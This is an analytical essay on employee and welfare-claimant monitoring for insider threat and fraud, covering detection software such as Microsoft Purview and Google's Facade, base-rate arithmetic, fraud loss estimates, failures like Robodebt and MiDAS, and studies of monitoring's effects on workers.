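# Security Rationales for AI Monitoring and the Concentration of Control

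## What the monitoring is and how it is justified

Behavioural monitoring is the continuous recording and analysis of what people do, such as their logins, messages, movements and payments, to judge or predict their conduct. Employers use it on staff, and governments use it on their own workforces and on people who pay tax or claim benefits. Both defend it mainly as protection against insider threat and fraud. Insider threat is the risk that someone with authorised access to an organisation harms it through theft, leaking, sabotage or carelessness. Fraud is deceiving an organisation to get money or some other benefit.

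A firewall does little against an insider whose access is genuine. Terry Childs, the principal network engineer in San Francisco's telecommunications department, had legitimate administrative access to the city's fibre-optic network and denied the city administrative control over parts of it. *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (Pistillo, Stix and colleagues, 2026) cites the case and argues that governments should now monitor AI models as insiders too.

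An everyday example of the second is a claimant who starts a job, hides the wages and keeps collecting unemployment benefit. Governments can look for this by comparing benefit payments with payroll records. This is a form of data matching, the comparison of records from different bodies to find inconsistencies or locate people.

### Insiders and fraudsters

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) defines an insider in *Defining Insider Threats* as anyone who has or had authorised access to an organisation's resources, or knowledge of them. This definition is broad enough to include a repair person with a badge.

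Security Magazine sorts insider incidents by intent. Malicious insiders abuse their access on purpose. Careless insiders do harm without meaning to, and CISA divides these cases into negligence (letting a stranger follow you through a secure door when you know the rule) and accident (mistyping an email address and sending a sensitive document to a competitor). Compromised insiders are people whose password or device has been taken over by an attacker who acts under their name.

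A large download at two in the morning could come from a careless, malicious or compromised insider, but the remedies differ. *Malicious Insider Threats*, an overview in the University of Nebraska at Omaha's repository, suggests better training or procedures for honest mistakes and better worker engagement for negligence. Neither requires continuous monitoring of staff. The case for such monitoring is strongest against malicious and compromised insiders, so a figure for "insider incidents" that includes careless ones can overstate it.

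Staff, claimants and outsiders can all commit fraud. A payroll clerk might add an invented employee and collect the wage, a claimant might lie about their own circumstances, and someone with no genuine relationship to the organisation might file for a tax refund in a stolen name. These groups sometimes work together, and CISA describes criminals who recruit an insider to make a fraud possible. Who gets monitored depends on which group is under suspicion. An organisation can look for a dishonest clerk by monitoring its payroll office, but to find dishonest claimants it has to monitor everyone who claims.

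### From log to action

Monitoring for insider threats relies mainly on two kinds of software. User activity monitoring records what a person does on a work device, including files opened, keystrokes and screen contents. Behaviour analytics learns a person's normal pattern of activity and flags departures from it. Paes (2026) argues in *Mapping Risks to Policy Mitigations for Enterprise Surveillance* that AI has made both better at detecting risk, and that privacy laws written for consumers leave it unclear how much privacy a monitored insider can expect.

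Microsoft's Purview Insider Risk Management is a convenient example because the company documents it in detail and sells it to ordinary employers. Suppose a sales manager at a firm that uses it resigns.

The first step is collecting data, which began before she resigned. The software draws on logs from the office suite Microsoft 365. All signals are off by default, and the employer chooses which to turn on. Microsoft lists signals including email, Teams chats, file sharing, printing, web browsing, door-badge records and the prompts that staff type into AI tools. A link to the personnel system can add resignation dates, poor performance reviews and demotions. The software can also scan messages for "employment stressor events", such as emotional outbursts and failure to take criticism. The theory is that bad behaviour at work can precede sabotage or a leak, though Microsoft also notes that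 most people do not respond maliciously to such stress.

Under a policy on data theft by departing staff, an employee's resignation is a triggering event, but she gets no score until the personnel system reports her leaving date. Investigators can still look her up before then. According to Microsoft's *Investigate insider risk management activities*, they can call up a report on up to 90 days of activity by someone no policy covers, for example after a tip.

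The software then compares her activity with a baseline, such as her own usual activity. For data leaving the company, it also compares her last 30 days with the norm for the whole organisation or for her peers. Microsoft's *Create and manage insider risk management policies* describes three ways to find those peers: people who use the same shared sites, people near her in the hierarchy, and people with similar job titles. Comparing her with peers avoids some false alarms. A salesperson, for example, emails outsiders far more than the average employee, but perhaps no more than other salespeople.

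Anomaly detection then picks out departures from the baseline, which can be unusual volumes of activity or unusual sequences of actions. For example, the manager might download a batch of files, rename them, email them to a private address and delete the copies. Each step alone is normal office work, but the sequence looks suspicious.

Google's engineers have published the arithmetic of their own detector, which the company has run since 2018, and it gives "unusual" an exact meaning. Kantchelian, Neo and colleagues (2024), in *Facade*, treat each event as a pair. The action, *a*, is access to some resource, which they describe by the set of people who have used it before. The context, *c*, is what the company knows about the employee's working life: role, meetings, code reviews, managers. Neural networks turn each half into a list of numbers, and the anomaly score is the distance between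 the two lists. To train the networks, the engineers treat real events as normal and manufacture suspicious ones by pairing one employee's action with another employee's context. They prove that, under idealised conditions, a model trained this way ranks events by a quantity called lift:

lift(*a*, *c*) = P(*a*, *c*) / (P(*a*) × P(*c*)) = P(*a* | *c*) / P(*a*)

A lower lift makes an access more suspicious. In an invented example, one in 1,000 accesses across the company is to a set of chip designs. Among payroll staff the figure is one in 100,000, so the lift, the ratio of the two rates, is 0.01 and the access scores as highly anomalous. Among chip engineers it is one in 50, so the lift is 20 and the access is not flagged. An access is suspicious only if it is much rarer among that kind of employee than across the company. Facade therefore cannot pick out a chip engineer who steals the designs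 she works on every day, a limit that Kantchelian and colleagues acknowledge.

At the sales manager's firm, the findings feed a risk score, a number used to rank how much suspicion a person or transaction deserves. In Microsoft's worked example, an employer sets thresholds of 10, 20 and 30 events a day on a file-sharing site, so 25 downloads would tend to produce a medium-severity alert. Optional "boosters" can raise the score. One applies when activity exceeds the person's norm for the day. Others apply when the person has an earlier violation on file, is senior, or has many people reporting to them, so the manager's score can depend on her record and position as well as her current activity.

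A human analyst then reviews the alert and either dismisses it as benign or confirms it and opens a case. The software lets an analyst dismiss up to 400 alerts at once. Once a case is open, an investigator can read the files and emails behind the alert and, if the employer has enabled the feature, view captures of the employee's screen. The software replaces names with pseudonyms by default, but an employer can change that setting. Review is the main protection against false positives, the innocent people or transactions that a system flags. Their number depends heavily on the base rate, the share of the monitored population that is guilty of what the system looks for. When that share is tiny, even an accurate detector can flag mostly innocent people.

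The last step is to act on the findings. For a minor mistake, Microsoft suggests sending a reminder notice or assigning refresher training. In more serious cases, the investigator can transfer the case to a system that preserves evidence for lawyers. People then decide outside the software whether to warn, dismiss or prosecute the person involved.

### What language models add

Facade ignores the content of documents. The first change language models bring to monitoring is that they can read this content. Microsoft's companion product, Communication Compliance, applies machine-learning classifiers and keyword matching to email, Teams, WhatsApp and exchanges with its Copilot assistant. The classifiers look for threats, harassment, profanity, money laundering and unauthorised disclosure. Microsoft states that no action follows until an investigator has looked at the message.

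Researchers are also building detectors that use language models to classify activity. *LLMs for Zero-Shot Threat Detection via Structured Risk Indicators* (Alghamdi, Layeghy and Portmann, 2026) describes a system that merges a worker's logons, device use, files, emails and web visits into one timeline and cuts it into overlapping windows of ten events. For each window, the system can retrieve the three most similar windows from that worker's preceding 500. One model fills in 17 risk indicators, and a second uses the sequence of indicators to label the activity benign or malicious. The insider test used simulated logs, so it demonstrates a method but provides little evidence about any real office.

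The second addition is a one-paragraph summary, drawn from all of a person's alerts, that an analyst can generate by pressing a button. It gives the triggering event, the last working date and the main risk factors. A version that Microsoft put into public preview in March 2026 shows these summaries alongside the person's role, employment status and earlier alerts.

Investigators can also ask the software questions in plain language. Microsoft's *Investigate insider risk alerts with Security Copilot and AI agents* gives examples, such as asking what recent activity raised someone's risk. An administrator can also tell the software in plain language which alerts to prioritize, for example those about anyone who shared design documents outside the company after resigning. An AI agent then sorts the alerts into those that need attention and those that are less urgent.

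Microsoft describes the resulting summaries as highlighting activity, *intent* and the relationships between events. Intent is the doubtful item in that list. Angdembay (2026), in *How Reliable Are Explanations of Language Models That Detect Insider Threats?*, examined detectors that write out each day of a worker's activity as text and score it by how badly a language model predicts that text:

score = average over the scored words of −log P(word | everything before it)

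A high score means only that the model predicted the day poorly. The day may be unusual for that worker, the worker may differ from the people in the training data, or the record may contain fields that are hard to predict for any worker. When Angdembay attached another worker's profile to a day of activity, the trained model's prediction error rose even though the behaviour was the same. Angdembay writes that an alert "is not evidence of misconduct", but readers can forget this more easily when they are given a fluent paragraph about someone's intent.

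Language models also lower the cost of monitoring. Google's engineers limited themselves to ten audits a day because analysts are expensive and tire of false alarms. Software that reads and summarises loosens that limit. It also makes it easy to redirect an existing system to a new target, since the administrator only has to write a different instruction.

### Mission creep, silence and control

Mission creep, which scholars also call function creep, is the use of a monitoring system for a purpose other than the one that justified it. Three questions identify it in a given case:

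1. What purpose did the organisation state when it adopted the system?
2. What use came later?
3. Did anyone with authority approve the change openly?

Texas A&M's *Insider Risk Management*, an outline of the Microsoft system, lists performance issues and visits to job sites among the system's signals. An employer might collect the same signals to catch data theft, and its managers might later use them to decide whom to pass over for promotion. The purpose would then have shifted from security to personnel decisions. If nobody announced the change, this would be the clearest case of mission creep. If the board debated it and told staff, the purpose would still have shifted, and the new use might still be a bad one, but someone accountable would have made a choice that others could contest.

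The first question is hard to answer because organisations often state their purposes broadly. CISA's account of insider threat includes workplace violence, under which it lists bullying and offensive jokes. Infosecurity Magazine reported that when CISA revised its mitigation guide in September 2026, the official presenting it named preventing violence and saving lives among the aims. An employer that adopts monitoring against "insider threat" in this sense could police rudeness without changing its stated purpose. In that case, what it told staff when it adopted the monitoring is better evidence of its purpose than the term "insider threat".

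A chilling effect occurs when people give up lawful speech, reading or association because they believe they are watched. Because the effect depends on this belief, it can occur even when a camera has no film in it, but not when nobody has heard of the monitoring system.

Power concentration is a shift of decisive control over an organisation or state to fewer people, who are subject to fewer checks. In Microsoft's Communication Compliance, a small-scale example, the concentration of control depends heavily on how an employer assigns permissions. Microsoft separates the administrators who write policies from the investigators who read flagged messages so that no individual has too much power. But it also offers a role that can create policies and review the matches for all of them.

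### Five claims

The security case for monitoring depends on the threat being real and detection working. Critics usually add three claims: that monitoring spreads to new uses, that people stop speaking freely, and that control becomes concentrated among fewer people. Each of these can be true or false independently of the others, though critics often present them as a sequence in which each step causes the next.

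Each claim about monitoring needs its own evidence, because one can be true when another is false. Insiders may do great harm even if detectors miss most of them. A detector may work well and never be used for anything except finding theft. People may stop speaking freely under a system that catches nobody, and an executive may gain a hold over rivals by reading their files even if everyone at the firm speaks as freely as before. Software that is poor at finding thieves may still be good enough to show who has been talking to a union.

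The five claims also need different kinds of evidence. Loss estimates and accuracy tests bear on the first two, while documented cases are needed to show the spread of uses. Experiments and population studies can show whether people censor themselves. Laws and contracts show who holds control today, but how far AI will concentrate that control is partly a forecast that no record can settle yet.

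## How large the threats are and how accurate detection is

Insiders and fraudsters do serious damage, but nobody can measure it directly because successful fraud stays hidden and employers who catch a thief often don't disclose the theft. Every published total therefore includes both recorded cases and an assumption about unknown ones.

### Fraud against the US government

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress, made the first estimate of fraud losses across the whole US government. Its *Fraud Risk Management* (2024) puts direct losses at $233 billion to $521 billion a year, or about 3% to 7% of what the government commits to spend. The data come from fiscal years 2018 to 2022, which include the pandemic relief programmes, where fraud was unusually high.

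GAO divided fraud into cases that courts or similar bodies had confirmed, cases that agencies had detected but not proved, and cases that nobody had detected. It collected figures on confirmed and suspected fraud from 12 agencies that account for about 90% of federal obligations. No data exist on undetected fraud, so GAO simulated it with a Monte Carlo model, which repeatedly draws a plausible value for each uncertain quantity and calculates a total. The published range is the middle 90% of the results. It reflects uncertainty within the model, so the true figure could lie outside the range if the model's assumptions about hidden fraud are wrong.

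The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees federal spending for the president, thought GAO's estimate implausible. When its officials excluded spending they considered at little or no risk, such as interest on the national debt, and applied GAO's upper percentage to the rest, they found the result too high to believe. GAO replied that OMB had no data showing the excluded areas to be safe, that the top of the range reflects pandemic conditions, and that nobody should apply a government-wide percentage to parts of the budget. This reply addresses OMB's calculation, but hidden fraud remains hard to measure. Estimates for the same programmes can also differ widely. The Small Business Administration's inspector general put potentially fraudulent pandemic loans at $200 billion, while the agency itself, using another method, put likely fraud in its pandemic programmes at $36 billion.

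Even the low end of GAO's range exceeds the 2022 obligations of all but eight federal agencies. The estimate supports spending on fraud prevention in general, but it gives little guidance on whom to monitor because it does not show how much of the money went to each group, such as dishonest claimants, contractors, officials or identity thieves.

Federal agencies have a statistically firmer figure for improper payments, meaning payments they should not have made or made in the wrong amount. They estimate it by checking the paperwork behind a random sample of payments. GAO's *Payment Integrity* (2026) gives a total of $186 billion for fiscal year 2025, of which about 82% was overpayment. This total could be higher or lower than the amount lost to fraud. It includes honest mistakes and missing documents, but it omits some programmes, and the reviewers do not look for forgeries.

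### Theft and fraud by staff

GAO defended its range partly by comparing it with a 5% figure from the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), a professional body for investigators. This is the examiners' own estimate of the share of revenue a typical organisation loses to fraud each year. ACFE's *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026) multiplies it by gross world product, about $111 trillion, to get global losses of more than $5.5 trillion. The multiplication adds no new evidence about fraud. It also treats output as if it were revenue, but revenue counts the same goods each time one firm sells them to another.

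The cases behind ACFE's survey are better evidence. Examiners described 2,402 completed investigations of people who had defrauded their own employers, with a median loss of $104,000. ACFE asked each examiner for the largest case they had investigated since January 2024, and 29% of respondents had investigated more than 20 cases in two years, so the sample over-represents large frauds. It also leaves out frauds that nobody discovered. The cases show that serious theft by staff happens in every kind of organisation, but not how common it is.

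In ACFE's cases, tips exposed 43% of the frauds, nearly three times as many as the next most common method, and more than half of the tips came from employees. Tips, internal audits and management reviews together exposed over 70%, so all other methods, including automated monitoring, exposed less than 30%. But the cases that surveillance or monitoring uncovered had a median loss of only $66,000. ACFE also found that active methods can expose a fraud up to four times faster than passive ones, such as a call from the police. These findings are evidence for the security case, although employers that monitor closely may differ from others in many ways, and software may be best at catching simple frauds.

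Offenders who were owners or executives caused a median loss of $475,000, compared with $50,000 for ordinary employees. An employer that monitors only junior staff would miss many of the worst cases, but senior managers often help decide whom the software covers.

### Vendor surveys of insider incidents

Companies that sell monitoring software often quote much higher figures than a $104,000 median. Ponemon Institute's *2026 Cost of Insider Risks* (2026), which the monitoring company DTEX sponsored, gives an average of $19.5 million per organisation per year. Its researchers interviewed 8,750 IT and security staff at 354 organisations.

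All those organisations had already suffered at least one material insider incident, so an employer cannot treat the average as its own expected loss. Careless staff accounted for $10.3 million of the average annual cost, malicious insiders for $4.7 million over an average of 6.3 incidents, and stolen credentials for $4.5 million. The case for continuous monitoring rests mainly on malicious insiders and stolen credentials, which together make up less than half of that cost.

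Ponemon also includes monitoring and surveillance in the cost of insider risk, along with investigation, containment and repair. Technology, including software licences, makes up 30% of the cost. An organisation that buys more monitoring software can therefore raise its measured cost of insider risk even if theft does not increase.

The 2026 summary gives little detail about how respondents arrived at their figures, but an earlier edition describes the method. For Ponemon Institute's *2022 Cost of Insider Threats Global Report*, respondents marked their estimates on a number line instead of supplying accounting records. The researchers collected costs over four weeks and scaled them up to a year. A firm with $500,000 of costs in those four weeks would count as losing $6.5 million a year, which is reasonable only if those weeks were typical. Ponemon states that its sampling is not scientific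 and that readers cannot apply margins of error to the results.

DTEX's *Insider Risk Costs Hit $19.5M USD Per Year* credits "behavioral intelligence", the kind of product DTEX sells, with saving $5.1 million. To know whether the software produced that saving, a researcher would need to compare organisations that bought it with organisations that didn't but had faced similar risks beforehand.

Gurucul's *2026 Insider Risk Report* (2026), another vendor survey, found that 90% of 725 security professionals reported an incident in the past year. About two-thirds named detection accuracy as their top challenge, which is a less convenient result for vendors.

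Extrapolation makes such surveys even less reliable. Florêncio and Herley (2011), in *Sex, Lies and Cyber-crime Surveys*, show how a few answers can determine a national total. If one person in a survey of 1,000 falsely claims to have lost $50,000, the average loss rises by $50 per respondent, which adds $10 billion to the estimate for a population of 200 million adults. Such errors do not cancel out, because respondents can overstate a loss by any amount but cannot report a loss below zero. In a 2006 US survey of identity theft with about 5,000 respondents, officials discarded two doubtful answers that would have tripled the estimate.

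Florêncio and Herley treat a mean far above the median as a sign that a few large losses account for most of the total. In ACFE's sample, the mean loss is $1,457,000, 14 times the median, even after ACFE capped the most extreme values. Case counts and medians are therefore safer evidence than totals. The threat is real and sometimes severe, but nobody knows its size to within a factor of two.

### The base-rate problem

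A worked example shows how much the base rate matters. Suppose a detector catches 90% of guilty people and wrongly flags 1% of innocent ones. An employer runs it on 100,000 staff, ten of whom are malicious insiders, and a benefits agency runs it on 100,000 claims, 5,000 of which are fraudulent.

| | Staff | Claims |
|---|---|---|
| Guilty | 10 | 5,000 |
| Guilty and flagged | 9 | 4,500 |
| Guilty and missed | 1 | 500 |
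| Innocent and flagged | about 1,000 | 950 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 0.9% | 83% |

The general formula comes from Bayes' theorem. If *p* is the base rate, *d* the share of guilty people the detector catches and *f* the share of innocent people it wrongly flags, then:

share of flags that are correct = (*p* × *d*) / (*p* × *d* + (1 − *p*) × *f*)

The detector flags about the same number of innocent people in both cases, but it flags far more guilty people at the benefits agency. An investigator there can expect to find fraud behind about five flags in six, while an investigator at the employer would work through about 112 flags for every real insider. The agency still has to clear 950 innocent claimants, which is serious if it stops their payments before investigating.

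Lie detectors have the same problem. *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), a National Research Council report for the US government, considers a group of 10,000 employees, 20 of them serious security violators. A test more accurate than any polygraph in real use, set to catch 16 of the 20, would also flag about 1,600 loyal employees. The report stresses that this result holds for any test of similar accuracy, and that the base rate of violators affects it far more than the accuracy or the threshold does. An employer can raise the threshold to reduce false positives, but then more violators pass.

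This arithmetic leaves out deterrence. The committee also noted that a test that catches few spies might still deter some people from spying, especially if they do not know how strict it is. Monitoring could deter theft in the same way, but an employer making that claim would need evidence that theft fell, not just a count of alerts.

Software that scores events instead of people makes the problem harder. In *Base-Rate Fallacy*, Axelsson (2000) considered a computer network that produces a million log records a day, 20 of them from intrusions. Even a detector that caught every intrusion would have to raise no more than one false alarm per 100,000 harmless records for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. With one false alarm per 1,000 harmless records, only about 2% of its alarms would be real. Axelsson expected operators to respond by ignoring the alarms, including the real ones.

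Repeated scoring has a similar effect on staff. If software wrongly flags 1% of innocent employees each day, and each day's errors are independent, 92% of innocent employees will be flagged at least once in a year of 250 working days. In practice the errors would cluster on people with unusual jobs or hours, so fewer employees would be flagged, but some would be flagged repeatedly.

### What a second check changes

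A second check can solve much of this problem if its errors are independent of the first check's errors. Suppose the employer runs another check, with the same error rates, on the roughly 1,009 staff it flagged. The second check confirms about eight of the nine insiders and wrongly confirms only 1% of the 1,000 innocent people, or about ten. Almost half of the people still flagged are insiders, though the second check misses about one insider whom the first had caught.

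Now suppose that the second check also flags half of the innocent people the first check flagged, because the same thing causes both errors. About 500 innocent people remain under suspicion alongside the eight insiders, so fewer than 2% of the suspects are guilty.

Real checks tend to resemble this second case. When an employee who has just moved teams opens unfamiliar files, one detector flags her for unusual access and another for departing from her peers, but both alerts have the same innocent cause. A human analyst usually sees the software's score and summary first, and may interpret ambiguous behaviour in that light. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* analyses, for network attacks, the approach of waiting for further alerts before acting, but an innocent cause that persists can trigger those alerts too. A better check uses a different kind of information. The analyst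 could, for instance, ask the employee's new manager whether the work required those files.

### Tests of insider-threat detectors

Researchers can seldom test detectors on real insiders, because employers rarely share staff logs and have few confirmed thefts to label. Many instead use the CERT dataset, which Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute built for this purpose. Its creators simulated the logins, emails, file use and web browsing of an imaginary workforce, then inserted the activity of malicious insiders (Glasser and Lindauer, *Bridging the Gap*, 2013).

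*Analyzing Data Granularity Levels for Insider Threat Detection Using Machine Learning* (Le, Zincir-Heywood and Heywood, 2020) reports detecting up to 85% of the malicious insiders in this data, with a false-positive rate of 0.78%. These rates are close to those of the invented detector above. Among 100,000 staff with ten malicious insiders, a detector with these rates would catch eight or nine of them and wrongly flag about 780 people.

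The dataset is useful for comparing methods, because every researcher works with the same logs and knows who the insiders are. Testing a detector on it can also reveal that the detector misses an obvious theft, but not how many false alarms it would raise in a real office, where people change projects, cover for sick colleagues and work strange hours before a deadline.

Its base rates can also mislead. A widely used version, 4.2, has 70 insiders among 1,000 staff, which is 700 times the base rate in the worked example. Those 70 insiders follow only three scripts. In one, an employee starts working after hours and uploads data to WikiLeaks. Version 6.2 has a more realistic base rate, with five insiders among 4,000 staff, but each insider accounts for 20 percentage points of the detection rate. Accuracy, the share of all people a detector classifies correctly, is not a useful measure when insiders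 are this rare, because software that never flagged anyone would be 99.99% accurate on the 100,000 staff in the example.

An older test suggests that detectors might miss more when behaviour is unfamiliar. Axelsson reviewed a US military-funded evaluation of intrusion detectors on simulated network traffic and reported that detection rates fell sharply when the attacks were new to the software. False alarms did not rise, but he suspected this was because the evaluators had changed the attacks and left the innocent background traffic much the same.

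Tests of language-model detectors on simulated logs, including the one by Alghamdi and colleagues, have the same limits. In *Audit-LLM* (2024), Song, Ma and colleagues describe a system in which one model divides the investigation into steps, another builds tools for examining the logs, and two more debate their conclusions until they agree. They tested it on two versions of the CERT dataset and one other dataset. The debate may remove careless errors, but it is not an independent check because both debaters depend on the same logs and tools. Language models' training data may also include descriptions of the CERT scripts, since the dataset has been public for more than a decade.

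The best evidence in favour of detection comes from a real workplace, Google, where Kantchelian and colleagues report a false-positive rate below 0.01% for the company's own detector, Facade. If an employer could achieve that rate per person, 100,000 staff would produce at most about ten false alarms, a hundredfold improvement on the detector in the table, and analysts could review each one carefully. But the result depends on the detailed records Google keeps of its employees' work, and real thefts are too rare to show how many insiders such a system misses.

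### Fraud systems in use

Fraud detection has an advantage over detecting spies, because fraud is usually far more common among claims than espionage is among staff. It can also recover money. The US Treasury credited machine learning with helping it prevent and recover $1 billion in cheque fraud in fiscal year 2024, although that figure doesn't measure false alarms.

Two of the best-known failures involved no machine learning. From October 2013 to August 2015, Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency let a rule-based system called MiDAS decide fraud cases without human review. MiDAS compared claimants' reports with employers' wage records, and sometimes spread a person's quarterly earnings evenly across weeks when they had not worked. It then sent a questionnaire, often to an online account the claimant no longer used, and treated a failure to reply as grounds for finding fraud. Claimants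 faced penalties of up to four times the money they had received.

The agency later re-examined its decisions and reversed 85% of 40,195 fully automated findings of fraud and 44% of 22,589 findings in which staff had played some part. Human involvement helped, but the error rate was still very high. These rates measure the share of accusations that were wrong, not the share of all honest claimants the system accused or how much real fraud it missed. The agency ended fully automated findings and refunded about $21 million, and in 2022 the state agreed to a further $20 million settlement.

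Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, made a similar mistake on a larger scale. It matched welfare records with annual income from the tax office to find overpaid benefits, whether or not the recipient had been dishonest. Welfare entitlements depended on fortnightly income, so the scheme divided the annual figure by the number of fortnights.

Suppose a woman earns A$1,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses her job and claims benefits for the other half. Her annual income of A$13,000 averages A$500 a fortnight. She truthfully reported no income while on benefits, but the averaging assigns her A$500 in each of those fortnights and produces a debt. She then has to prove that she does not owe it, perhaps with payslips from years earlier. The error affects people with irregular work, and a more sophisticated detector would not correct it, because annual totals do not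 show how much someone earned each fortnight.

The government conceded in 2019 that averaging alone was not a lawful basis for a debt. The Federal Court found in 2021, when it approved a class-action settlement, that the government had raised about A$1.76 billion in invalid debts against some 433,000 people. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". Ministers had expected it to save billions, but according to the Commission it cost about A$565 million more than it saved.

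From 2017 to 2021, Rotterdam ranked welfare recipients with a machine-learning model that combined hundreds of decision trees and used 315 pieces of information about each person. Its developers trained it on 12,707 past investigations. Such data can bias a model because they cover only the people whom officials chose to investigate, and the model may learn the officials' habits along with real signs of fraud.

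Rotterdam suspended its model in 2021 after its own court of audit warned of possible bias. The city gave the model and its code to journalists at Lighthouse Reports and WIRED when other cities refused. In *Inside the Suspicion Machine* (2023), the journalists changed one characteristic at a time and found that being a woman, having children or speaking poor Dutch could raise a person's score. Outside experts considered the model's performance little better than guessing. The journalists' tests did not measure how many people in each group the model wrongly flagged.

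Amsterdam tried to avoid these problems with Smart Check, a simpler model that used 15 characteristics and left out nationality and gender. *Inside Amsterdam's high-stakes experiment to create fair welfare AI* (2025), by MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and Trouw, reports that an early version wrongly flagged applicants without Dutch nationality more often than Dutch ones. After the developers reweighted the training data, the difference largely disappeared in tests, and the results looked good enough to proceed to a live pilot. The pilot, on about 1,600 applications in 2023, revealed bias in the other direction, as Smart Check wrongly flagged Dutch nationals and women more often. It was also no better than caseworkers at choosing whom to investigate, and the city ended the project that November.

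The UK Department for Work and Pensions uses a model to look for fraud in requests for advances on Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit. In an internal fairness analysis from February 2024, the department's analysts found statistically significant differences in outcomes by age, disability, marital status and nationality, but the department kept using the model. The analysts did not test for differences by race, sex or religion. The Public Law Project, a legal charity, obtained the analysis, and the Guardian reported on it in December 2024.

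The department replied that the analysis raised no immediate concern about discrimination, because a member of staff always makes the final decision on a claim. This review could prevent a wrongful refusal, but an innocent claimant may still wait longer for money while staff investigate. Michigan's 44% reversal rate is a reason to measure how often human reviewers correct the software.

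## Experiments and field studies of monitored workers

A detector that misses many thieves might still reduce theft if staff know it is there. Researchers can test this by comparing how people work with and without monitoring. The strongest result in favour of monitoring comes from American chain restaurants. *Cleaning House* (Pierce, Snow and McAfee, 2013) found that theft-detection software cut the theft it could detect by about a fifth, while sales rose.

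### Theft in restaurants

In a scam known as the wagon wheel, a waiter takes payment for a cola, then uses the till system to move that cola to the bill of a new table that has also ordered one. Two customers each pay for a cola, the system records one sale, and the waiter keeps the difference.

Restaurant Guard, made by the till-system company NCR, looks for this and five similar patterns in a restaurant's sales records. During the study it sent managers a weekly report that named the waiters responsible. NCR preferred missing thefts to accusing innocent people, so the software flags only cases that a waiter could hardly explain away. The base-rate problem is also much milder than in a search for spies, because theft is common in restaurants. The software flagged a loss in about 13% of the weeks that individual waiters worked.

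Pierce and colleagues obtained records from 392 restaurants in five chains, covering up to two years between March 2010 and February 2012. All the restaurants adopted NCR's monitoring software, on dates that depended on the installation team's schedule and apparently not on how much their waiters stole. NCR also ran the software on records from before adoption, so the researchers could count suspicious transactions that managers couldn't yet see.

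The staggered dates make a "difference-in-differences" comparison possible. Suppose flagged theft falls from $100 to $70 a week at a restaurant that has just installed the software, and from $100 to $92 over the same weeks at one still waiting for it. The second restaurant's $8 fall must have another cause, such as a quiet season, so the estimated effect of the software is the remaining $22. Pierce and colleagues made this comparison across all the restaurants at once with a regression:

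*Y*(*i*, *t*) = *a*(*i*) + *g*(*t*) + *β* × *T*(*i*, *t*) + error

*Y* is the outcome, such as flagged theft, at restaurant *i* in week *t*. The term *a* accounts for lasting differences between restaurants, and *g* accounts for whatever affects all restaurants in a given week. *T* is 1 once a restaurant has the software and 0 before, so *β* is the software's effect.

Flagged theft fell by about $24 per restaurant per week, or 22%. The drop grew from $7 in the first month to $48 in the third. Revenue rose by $2,975 a week, about 7%, and tips rose slightly as a share of the bill. The researchers also reran the analysis 60 times with randomly assigned installation dates. They almost never found a significant effect, and never one as large as with the real dates.

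Most of the change came from waiters who kept their jobs. Managers rarely fired the people in the reports, because training replacements is expensive and accusations cause resentment. Many just told staff that the software existed. Waiters with a history of flagged thefts did become more likely to leave, though not in the weeks right after a report. Pierce and colleagues suspect that they went to restaurants where stealing was easier, which would mean that some of the losses one employer avoided shifted to others.

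The rise in sales probably has to do with tips. American waiters earn much of their income from tips, so those who can no longer steal can make up the money by selling more drinks or giving better service. In the version they published two years later, Pierce, Snow and McAfee (2015) also consider whether honest waiters worked harder because the restaurant seemed fairer, and whether staff thought managers were now watching everything.

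The size of the sales gain is less certain than the fall in theft. The gain is more than 120 times the fall in flagged theft, and estimates from alternative versions of the analysis range from about $2,800 to $6,900 a week. Some of it may be money that waiters had been pocketing undetected. The restaurants received a second NCR product at the same time, a weekly ranking of waiters by productivity. Bartenders were not ranked but showed similar gains, which suggests that the rankings were not the main cause.

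The researchers measured theft with the same software that was meant to prevent it, so a waiter who gave up the wagon wheel scam and started taking steaks home would appear to have stopped stealing. The result is still much better evidence of deterrence than a vendor's count of alerts, because the study includes data from before monitoring began and from restaurants that did not have it yet. Pierce and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment by Nagin and colleagues (2002) in call centres where staff reported donations that nobody had made. It found that a higher risk of audit led some staff to invent fewer donations.

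### Average effects across workplaces

Most studies of monitored workers measure performance rather than theft. A 2022 meta-analysis by Ravid and colleagues combined studies of more than 23,000 people, including call-centre staff, office workers and police on patrol. It found no link between monitoring and performance, and more stress under every type of monitoring, according to Scientific American's *Bosses are using AI to spy on employees' productivity*.

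König (2024) also concluded that the overall effect of monitoring on performance appears neutral, in *Electronic Monitoring at Work*, a review for the 2025 volume of an annual psychology journal. He told Scientific American that workers may improve briefly but then "become habituated". He pointed to growing evidence that even body cameras do little to change how police officers behave in the long run.

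Siegel, König and Lazar (2022), in *The impact of electronic monitoring on employees' job satisfaction, stress, performance*, give the size of these effects. They pooled 70 samples and expressed each relationship as a correlation, which runs from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no relationship:

| Outcome | Correlation with monitoring |
|---|---|
| Performance | −0.01 |
| Job satisfaction | −0.10 |
| Stress | 0.11 |
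| Counterproductive behaviour | 0.09 |

These numbers are small. A correlation of 0.11 means that monitoring accounts for about 1% of the variation in stress between people. The findings give little support to employers' argument that monitoring raises output, or to the idea that it makes the typical worker miserable.

Counterproductive behaviour is the outcome closest to insider threat. It covers deliberate breaches of an organisation's rules, such as wasting its resources, slacking or humiliating colleagues. It correlates positively with monitoring, with monitored workers behaving slightly worse. Monitoring may provoke misconduct, but employers with a misconduct problem may also be more likely to monitor, and a pooled correlation cannot separate the two explanations.

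The studies behind these averages vary widely in quality. In one laboratory experiment that Siegel and colleagues mention, undergraduates put wooden pegs in a box for five minutes. They had no career at stake and no time to get used to the observer. Field studies avoid this problem, but many took place in call centres, where work is already highly standardised. Siegel and colleagues think laboratory studies probably understate how much monitoring affects people in real jobs.

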